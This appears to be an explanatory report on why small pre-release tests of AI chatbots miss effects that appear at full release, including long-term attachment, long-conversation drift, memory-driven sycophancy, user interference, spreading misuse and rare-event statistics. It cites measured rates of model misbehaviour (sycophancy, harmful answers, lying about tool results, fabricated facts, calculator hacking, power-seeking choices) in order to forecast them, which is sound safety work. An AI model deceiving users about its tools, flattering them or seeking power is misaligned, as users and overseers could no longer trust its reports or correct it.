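*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured how a chatbot's appeal changes with use. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by adjusting its internal activations. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and behaved like a friend, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

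In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, narrowing the gap by about 0.36 points. A one-week test would have found an average gap of about 10 points, roughly two and a half times the gap at the end. If the gap kept narrowing at this rate, it would disappear after about 11 more sessions. It might also level off, as the changes at Google did, and four weeks of data aren't enough to tell which will happen.

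Participants became more attached even as the appeal faded. Each week, they rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster over the month. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so a developer that only collects ratings after each conversation would miss it.

A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single conversation and questioned them a month later. One conversation with a warm version had no significant effect on their wish for AI companionship in future, but four weeks of conversations with it raised that wish by 5.8 points compared with a cold version. A one-day test would not have revealed this effect, even with more people. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between warm and cold versions throughout the month. A short test is probably a better guide to whether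 people find a model useful than to whether they will keep enjoying its personality.

The amount of daily use may matter as well as the number of weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the month-long OpenAI and MIT study in which the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or to one of two voice modes. For the same amount of use, people with a voice mode ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people with text, but these advantages faded among those who talked for longer each day. That pattern is also only a correlation, and participants averaged just 5.3 minutes a day, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

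A developer can look for such effects by giving a few thousand randomly chosen people the new version a month or more before everyone else. But a one-month test can't show the effects of a year of use, and unless the developer is willing to wait that long, its only evidence of those effects is how people fared with earlier models.

### Long conversations

Microsoft discovered problems with long conversations in February 2023, when it opened the chat mode of its Bing search engine to a limited group. After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that 71% of the ratings on AI-written answers were thumbs up. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, it reported, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful replies in a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. Microsoft believed that long sessions confused the model about which question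 it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. A few people had chatted for two hours, and some used the chat for entertainment, a use Microsoft had not fully foreseen.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) says that specialists had repeatedly tried to break the product before the preview. The problem emerged in the preview because ordinary users could talk for as long as they liked. Microsoft responded by limiting people to five exchanges per session and 50 a day. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* says that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

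Long conversations are easy to miss when they make up only 1% of the total, because a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of including none. Yet they would contain at least 9% of all messages if the other conversations had five messages each. A team should grade more long conversations than a random sample would include, and report the rate of bad replies by position in the conversation. It also needs new tests whenever it raises the limit on conversation length, because data from sessions capped at five exchanges don't cover the sixth.

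A model can also drift away from the user's tone or its instructions. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed models through 100 turns. DeepSeek and GPT models told to be sarcastic became less hostile, and models told to be cold became warmer, both moving towards their default style. A developer that relies on a system prompt to keep a chatbot from acting like a friend should check whether the prompt still works late in a conversation.

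### Accumulated memory

Many chatbots also carry information from one conversation to the next, and one aim of the GPT-4o update was to make better use of ChatGPT's memory. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested how such information affects advice. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked several models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without the students' histories, and measured how often the models failed to point out that the user had done something wrong.

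Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the chat history revealed about the student, increased this kind of sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The sample was small, but the differences between models are a good reason to test each new model with realistic memories.

The way software writes memories may explain part of the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared three memory systems with models given the original conversation. The memory systems made sycophancy up to 40% more common, seemingly mainly because they saved a user's mistaken belief but left out the context that corrected it.

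*PersistBench* (2026) found that memory caused about as much sycophancy in a single exchange as after a longer conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 98% of the time in both cases. If this holds for other models, a team can test for the problem quickly by loading months of memories into an account and asking one question. The memories should come from real, consenting long-term users. In a one-week A/B test, the old version will have written most of the memories, so the team should also have the new version write its own memories from some old conversations.

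### When many people get the same advice

Other effects depend on the share of people who have the new version, regardless of how long they have used it. Suppose 1,000 people in a city want a restaurant table on Friday night. The well-known restaurants have 600 tables, and a restaurant that nobody knows has 30. With the old chatbot, 60% of people find a table. The new version recommends the unknown restaurant.

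If 1% of people have the new version, all ten get a table there. The other 990 compete for 600 tables, and 60.6% succeed. The A/B test shows a benefit of 39.4 percentage points. At full release, the city has only 630 tables, so at most 63% of people can succeed and the true benefit is at most 3 points. The test measured the ten users' benefit correctly, but they benefited because almost nobody else had the same advice.

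*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) defines the effect at full release as the average outcome if everyone has the new version minus the average if nobody does. Neither situation occurs in an ordinary A/B test, because a fixed share of the population has the new version throughout.

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) measured how the effect of advice depends on the share of people who receive it. About 92,000 unemployed people in Denmark used a government website that gave some of them personalised information about vacancies or suggestions of other occupations. The researchers randomly varied the share of people who received advice in each region. In regions where the share was below 50%, advice raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the next year. In regions where it was above 75%, recipients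 did no better than people without advice, because they were competing with one another for similar jobs. A trial on 1% of job seekers would probably have shown a gain that disappeared at full release.

The effect can even change sign. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran simulations in which 20 AI agents chose between two roads each day, and each road slowed as more agents used it. All the agents received information about the previous day's traffic, and some were also warned that others might switch to the emptier road.

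| Agents with the warning | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 71 minutes |
| 5 of 20 | 65 minutes |
| 10 of 20 | 69 minutes |
| 15 of 20 | 80 minutes |
| 20 of 20 | 95 minutes |

A developer that tested the warning on a quarter of the agents would have concluded that it saved time. When all 20 agents received the warning, nearly all avoided the emptier road and crowded onto the other. These agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini. Two other model families responded less extremely, and groups of people split almost evenly between the roads, so a trial with human drivers would not have predicted the result for agents.

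A new version can also hurt people who don't have it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an AI tool that wrote cover letters for paying members of the job site Freelancer.com. Access seemed to raise a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, although that estimate was fragile. After the launch, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether it got a reply fell by 52%, including for letters written without the tool. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier and may explain some of the fall. The researchers found no change in total hiring, so part of any benefit to the tool's users was probably a loss to other applicants.

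An A/B test can also understate a benefit when users share what they learn. If people with the new version discover a better way to phrase requests and post it online, people with the old version may copy it. Both groups then improve, and the comparison leaves out the improvement they share.

For some effects, a team can measure a small part and calculate the rest. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) does this for writers who lose originality because others use the same model. Let Δ be the extra risk, compared with human work, that two users' ideas overlap, and let X be the number of other users. The chance of at least one such overlap is approximately

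1 − exp(−XΔ)

If Δ is 0.0001, the chance of at least one overlap is 1% with 100 other users and 63% with 10,000. The team can estimate Δ before release by comparing pairs of outputs. The formula assumes that overlaps are independent, so it gives only a rough forecast.

### Randomising whole groups

The standard remedy for interference is to randomise whole groups. In the restaurant example, the developer would give the new version to everyone in some cities and nobody in others. It would then find the correct benefit of about 3 points, as long as people in one city don't compete for tables in another.

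The cost is a loss of precision, because people in the same city tend to have similar outcomes. Let n be the total number of people, m the number in each city, and ρ the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between cities. The effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 cities of 1,000 people and ρ = 0.01, the 100,000 participants give about as much information as 9,100 independent ones. The 95% margin of error for the benefit grows from about 0.6 points to 2.0. The team could still detect a benefit of 3 points but would probably miss one of 1 point. To reduce the margin much further, the team needs more cities, because adding people in the same 100 cities can never raise the effective sample above 100 / 0.01 = 10,000.

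*Cluster Randomized Designs for One-Sided Bipartite Experiments* (2022) notes that a team can estimate this loss of precision from past data, but not the bias from interference, because everyone in those data had the old version. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017) suggests randomising individuals in one part of the population and whole groups in another. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, users are affecting one another. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they are not. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) describes two such comparisons of almost the same size, one of which detected interference while the other was too small to detect a plausible amount.

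Users must also interact mostly within their own group. A company's shared workspace or a school may work well for advice that colleagues or pupils pass on. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the video platform Kuaishou substantially reduced spillovers by designing its groups around how users share content. No grouping can contain a discussion on a public forum that everyone reads. Where groups are practical, the Danish design is the most informative, because the developer can see whether the benefit shrinks as the share of users rises from, say, 10% to 50% to 90%.

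### Deliberate misuse

Full release brings in more people who look for weaknesses, whether for money, amusement or more harmful reasons, and tell others what they find. Most limited releases include few such people. Microsoft said one reason for its limited preview of Bing was to learn how people might misuse it, and it required users to log in partly to discourage abuse.

Misuse will usually be less common in a limited release than it is later. Suppose one user in 100,000 would find a particular weakness within a month. In a test with 10,000 users, there is only about a 10% chance that anyone finds it. With ten million users, about 100 people will. If one of them publishes the method and 50,000 others copy it, misuse will be about 500 times as common as the original rate implied. More test data would make the estimate of the original rate more precise, but it wouldn't predict the copying.

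People also adapt to safeguards. When the developer blocks one approach, some look for another, so a safeguard that stopped 99% of last month's attempts may stop a smaller share of next month's. Retesting the safeguard on the old attempts would not reveal this decline.

The best test before full release is to pay skilled outsiders to attack the exact system the public will receive. They should have weeks to work, share their discoveries with one another, and try again after each repair. This shows what determined people can achieve, but Microsoft rightly distinguishes it from measuring how often harm occurs. No small test can predict how often people will misuse a model after full release, because that depends on what a few users discover and how widely it spreads. It is safer for the developer to assume that any weakness the testers find will be public soon after release, and to decide whether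 it could accept the damage if thousands of people exploited the weakness.

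## Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in the test

Some behaviours are so rare that a limited release will probably miss them, even if the users and the software never change. A team that finds no cases can still infer that the behaviour is uncommon, because a common one would almost certainly have appeared. The strength of this evidence depends on how many conversations the team graded and how many different people they came from.

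### What zero cases show

Suppose graders check n independent conversations and find no cases of a behaviour whose true prevalence is p. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

At any higher prevalence, the team would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

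p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if 100,000 conversations contain no cases, the prevalence could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, or 30,000 cases in a billion conversations.

The 3 in the 3/n bound applies only to 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, written for small medical trials, prefers the exact bound, 1 − α^(1/n), because it lets researchers choose the error rate α. With α = 0.01, or 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n, which may suit a behaviour that could injure someone.

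Demonstrating very high reliability therefore takes a very large test. A system with "five nines" of reliability succeeds 99.999% of the time, so it fails once in 100,000 tries. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 tries without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using a majority vote of eight answers. On five question templates, the model had no failures within a budget of 100,000 evaluations, which was too few to estimate its failure rate.

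The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Drug-safety staff use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after the trials, once the drug was on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. Likewise, a beta test of 1,000 conversations gives a bound of 0.3% for every behaviour that didn't appear in it, including behaviours that never happen.

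The rule also applies to subgroups. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 test conversations were about personal advice, and advice will make up 70% of conversations at full release. The bound for advice is 3 in 20,000, or 15 per 100,000. If the behaviour occurs only in advice conversations, its overall prevalence at full release could be as high as 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 per 100,000, which is 3.5 times the bound that ignores the change in shares.

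*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says that when a trial reports no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. For an AI model, this mostly means asking what share of cases the grader misses. If the grader catches 60% of them, finding none in 100,000 conversations gives an upper bound on the rate of 3 / (0.6 × 100,000), or 5 per 100,000. The team can estimate the 60% by testing the grader on known cases, but a behaviour this rare may have few real examples, and invented ones may be easier to spot.

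### Many conversations from the same users

The rule of three assumes that conversations are independent, but the same person tends to ask for similar things in similar ways. If one person's habits trigger a behaviour, it may appear in several of that person's conversations and in nobody else's. The formula for the effective sample size when randomising whole cities also applies here, with users in place of cities.

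With 1,000 users, 100 conversations each and a within-user correlation ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 100,000 conversations have an effective sample size of about 16,800, so the bound rises about sixfold, to about 18 per 100,000. A billion conversations could contain almost 180,000 cases.

| Users | Conversations per user | Effective sample size | Upper bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
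| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 69,000 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 16,800 | 18 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 153 |

Putting an effective sample size into a zero-case formula is an approximation. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* recommends the same substitution when some patients are not followed to the end of a trial. Its formula splits the 5% error between the two ends of the interval, which raises the constant from 3 to about 3.7.

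A simple model shows why the bound rises so much. Suppose a few prone users trigger the behaviour in 5% of their conversations and other users never do. This produces a within-user correlation of about 0.05. A prone user with 100 conversations would almost certainly have at least one case, so the test mainly shows whether any of the 1,000 users is prone. If none is, up to 3 in 1,000 people could still be prone at full release. The prevalence could then be 0.3% × 5%, or 15 per 100,000, which is close to the 18 from the formula. More conversations with the same people would hardly lower this bound.

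The team can't estimate the correlation from a test with no cases. It can use a value from a similar but more common behaviour, or from the old version's logs, and report the bound for several values. In the worst case, ρ = 1, each user counts as a single conversation and the bound for 1,000 users is 0.3%.

### A detection threshold for unknown behaviours

The rule of three applies to a behaviour the team has already named. New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to find, because one strange reply among hundreds of thousands may not look like part of a pattern. Williams and colleagues addressed this in their study of how well OpenAI could forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4. They preregistered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur above a certain prevalence, recording it publicly before they looked at the traffic they would use to check the forecasts.

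They assumed that their audit would find any new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. They also assumed that there were at most 10 such behaviours, and accepted a 5% chance of missing any that were above the threshold. The chance of missing at least one of ten behaviours is no more than the sum of the ten separate chances, so each behaviour gets an error of 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. The threshold θ is then the prevalence at which

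P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N replies) = 0.005

For a rare behaviour in a large sample, the number of occurrences follows a Poisson distribution with mean Nθ. A Poisson count with a mean of 20 has a 0.5% chance of being below 10. With about 700,000 replies,

θ = 20 / 700,000 ≈ 2.9 per 100,000

A behaviour just below this threshold could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies and still escape the audit.

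For a named behaviour with no cases in 700,000 replies, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.43 per 100,000, nearly seven times lower than the threshold for unknown behaviours. Most of the difference comes from requiring 10 occurrences, since the threshold would still be 2.2 per 100,000 if only one new behaviour were possible. The limit of 10 unknown behaviours has little effect, because allowing 100 would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000.

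The assumption that the audit misses nothing above the minimum matters more. If the audit recognised only half the occurrences and needed to recognise 10, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it never recognised a behaviour as misconduct, no sample would be large enough. Williams and colleagues have some evidence that the audit works, since it would have caught a new behaviour in an earlier model before release. They call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour.

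The calculation also treats the replies as independent. A developer using it for a limited release with many replies per user should replace N with the effective sample size. The threshold would be 20 per 100,000 with 100,000 independent replies, and about 119 per 100,000 with an effective sample of 16,800.

### Prompts that fail only occasionally

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good reply many times and then a bad one. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) measured how often this happens by collecting up to 150 replies to each prompt in a safety benchmark. Qwen 2.5 7B gave no unsafe reply in its first five attempts at 4,923 of the prompts, but by the 150th attempt, 16% of those prompts had produced at least one. The overall share of unsafe replies rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%.

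A team that wants to estimate prevalence can therefore collect one reply per prompt and spend its budget on more prompts. Finding out which prompts are dangerous requires many replies to each, but a team can sample some prompts more than others, because a classifier that read the prompts' text could partly predict which apparently safe ones would fail later.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repeated sampling also changed the ranking of some models, so a comparison based on one reply per request could favour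 a model that is less safe when users can keep trying.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues use these small probabilities to forecast a model's behaviour on many more prompts than the team has tested. They call the probability that a prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. Two prompts may both get acceptable replies but have elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred, and the second prompt is much more useful for a forecast.

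The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, the method assumes that, among the highest scores,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The team fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. It then sets S to 1/n and solves for ψ, which gives the score that about one prompt in n should exceed.

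The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies unusually large values, such as record floods. The maximum of many random quantities tends to follow one of three types of distribution, almost regardless of how the individual values are distributed. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is approximately straight at the top end. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel distribution to fit, by analogy with how models improve during training, but they don't prove that it must.

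On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides ln p by the same factor, which is 1.5 in the invented example below.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

One reply to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have shown no cases of the behaviour. Among 100,000 prompts, the one most likely to produce it is forecast to do so about once in 60 tries.

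Jones and colleagues forecast three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above a chosen level, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply if the model answers each prompt once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

These measures can differ greatly. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no prompt exceeds the 50% level, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Worst-query risk matters most when someone can find a good prompt and reuse it. Aggregate risk is more relevant to ordinary users, who mostly ask once and accept the answer.

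To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test requests instead of the ten worst, was too low 72% of the time.

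Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, though the error shrank as the test grew. Forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by an average factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of thousands. Any forecast from ten points depends heavily on which ten prompts happened to be in the test. A developer can estimate this dependence by repeating the calculation on random halves of its test prompts.

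The method also did fairly well on less hostile prompts. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs and tested whether any of them led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the misaligned answer to a two-option question, for example by seeking power. Forecasts of the highest probability any prompt would give the misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test made the misaligned answer more likely than the other. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

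All these forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both sets from the same pool. The "deployment" set was a larger sample, at most about 1,000 times the size of the test set. The 72% therefore describes only how well the method handles the increase in scale.

Real users may send prompts unlike any in the test, especially once a way around a safeguard has spread online. Jones and colleagues hope that past traffic or a small beta test will represent future use for many risks, but they did not study what happens when they don't. A developer should at least make separate forecasts for important groups of users, and treat the results as limited evidence about people who look for weaknesses.

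### Importance sampling

Most of Jones and colleagues' experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Counting all harmful replies directly would take thousands of samples per prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events.

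They sample from a modified version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the modification. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes reply x, and q(x) the probability that the modified model does. Let h(x) be 1 if a grader labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. With k replies from the modified model,

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

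The ratio p/q acts as a weight, as in reweighting. If the modified model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular reply, that reply gets a weight of 1/1,000.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the modified one does so once in ten. A sample of 500 replies from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. About 50 of 500 replies from the modified model would be harmful. If each harmful reply has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's true rate.

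In practice, the weights vary, and a few large ones can make the estimate very noisy. This happens when the modified model rarely writes the kind of harmful reply the original would write. The modified model must also be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can, or the estimate will leave some out. Angell and colleagues therefore chose the modification that kept the estimate's variance low, which was not always the one that produced the most harm.

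Their method matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer, with the largest reduction for rare behaviours. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, which matter to many more users, although the researchers tested only 20 leading questions for each.

The smallest estimates, some of them below one in a billion, may be right, but the comparison can't confirm them. By the rule of three, 10,000 replies with no harmful ones are consistent with a probability of up to 3 in 10,000. The researchers also left out of the comparison any request for which direct sampling produced no harmful replies.

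Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. The rewordings generally kept the meaning, but often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the riskiest wording raised Phi-4's probability from about one in a million to 19%. A developer that tests only one phrasing of each dangerous request, even thousands of times, could therefore badly misjudge what will happen when many people ask in their own words.

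Testing many wordings of requests helps estimate how often rare behaviour will appear. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts whose probability of eliciting the behaviour is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if 99.9% of test prompts have a probability of at most 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will exceed 10%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to predict results for the other 70% this way, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both parts. Predicting the risk from entirely new requests would be harder.

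The method needs the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own models but an outside tester usually can't. The grader's mistakes also carry over into the estimates. Angell and colleagues tested single exchanges with fairly small models that don't reason before answering, and chose prompts likely to cause trouble. To turn such estimates into a prevalence, a developer would have to average them over a representative sample of real prompts.

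Importance sampling can also help in choosing which conversations to grade. For failures too rare to appear in a random sample, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the resulting bias.

Suppose a behaviour occurs once in a million conversations, and a filter marks as risky 1% of conversations, which contain 90% of the cases. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would contain only 0.2 cases on average. If the team instead grades 100,000 risky conversations and 100,000 others, it can expect nine cases among the risky ones. Because risky conversations make up 1% of the total, those nine cases add 1% × 9 / 100,000, or 0.9 per million, to the estimated overall prevalence. This matches the risky conversations' true contribution, which is 90% of one per million.

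The other 100,000 conversations will almost certainly contain no cases. If so, by the rule of three, the prevalence among the unmarked 99% could still be as high as 30 per million. A random sample of 200,000 with no cases would have given an upper bound of 15 per million. The skewed sample is much better for measuring a risk the team knows how to look for, but worse for ruling out a risk the filter misses.

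### Models seen only through their outputs

An outside tester who can only send prompts and read replies needs another method. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a small probability into a product of larger ones. If A is a mild form of a behaviour, B a more severe form and C the form of interest, then

P(C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given B)

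They applied this to extremely long replies, which are expensive for whoever runs the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth that produced the longest replies, all at least 878 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then made small random changes to those prompts, discarding any change that brought the reply below 878 tokens. The longest tenth of the new replies had at least 1,719 tokens. After another round, the cut-off was 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the replies in the final round reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of a reply that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000.

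This took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of random prompts would have produced only one such reply on average, too few for a useful estimate. Across the models they tested, Eshra and colleagues needed between 200 and 3,700 evaluations. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%. They also sampled directly in four cases, and their average estimates agreed with the direct results. They don't claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events.

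The method needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, so that the search can move towards it. Length is easy to measure, and a flattery score from 1 to 9 might also work. A yes-or-no behaviour with no milder form has no intermediate values to guide the search.

The prompts are also very different from what people write. Each consists of 40 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary of a second model, and the choice of that second model changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. The cloud provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their probabilities do not estimate how common runaway replies are in deployment. A tester could still use the method to find out which of two versions of a model is more likely to produce runaway replies to the same set of random prompts. Estimating how often users will see such a reply requires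 prompts from real conversations.

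## Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying recorded conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can test its next model on millions of real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called deployment simulation, which cuts a conversation off after one of the user's messages, has the new model write the next reply, and checks that reply for misbehaviour. No user sees the new replies, so a developer can run the test before anyone outside the company has the model.

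Williams and colleagues compared such forecasts with what the models later did in ChatGPT. The forecasts gave warning of some large changes, but on average they were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

### How the replay works

The procedure has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each message, it keeps the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and discards the rest.
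2. The new model replies to each prefix, using software as close as possible to the live product's.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet.
4. The team adds anything it finds to its list of behaviours, freezes the grader's instructions for each one, and counts. The share of replayed replies that show a behaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real replies from the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

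Suppose the team replays 200,000 prefixes and the grader finds 24 replies that help with a crime. The forecast is 12 per 100,000 replies. If the grader later finds 84 such replies among 700,000 real ones, the actual rate is also 12 per 100,000.

Hand-written prompts require someone to imagine each failure in advance, while a replay uses whatever people happened to ask. The developer can therefore search more widely by spending more on computing instead of staff. However, OpenAI says that in these experiments the method can only measure failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages.

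### The conversations and the graders

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer.

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
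| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

The researchers made forecasts for three of the four models, because they used GPT-5 only as the source of prefixes for GPT-5.1. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the results, but the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The researchers left out enterprise accounts, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, the API, Codex and OpenAI's own staff. They also left out everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who refuse may well discuss more private matters, and the study can't show how the models behave in their conversations.

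GPT-5 Thinking checked only the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine, which the paper groups as misalignment and evaluation awareness, include lying about a tool's results and claiming to work in the background. For these nine, the grader also read the model's reasoning. For example, a statement counts as a "fabricated fact" only if it contradicts what the model had indicated in its reasoning.

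The study compares replay with two simpler forecasts. The no-change forecast assumes each kind of misbehaviour will be as frequent as it was in the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For each behaviour, the researchers fitted a line to data from three earlier models, relating the log of the failure rate on these prompts to the log of the rate in real use. They then read the forecast for GPT-5.4 off the line. They could do this for only nine kinds of disallowed content, and three points are very few for fitting a line.

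### How accurate the forecasts were

Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. None of the models had failed on any of the prompts for that category, so the prompts gave no predicted direction. Without these three cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the prompts in 7 of 10. But the lack of a prediction was a failure, since extremist content became about 18 times as common with GPT-5.1, though it remained very rare. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, which is little better than guessing.

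Across all 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the later rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000 and behaviours that are common in one model are mostly common in the next. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. Both forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

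The following examples are rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

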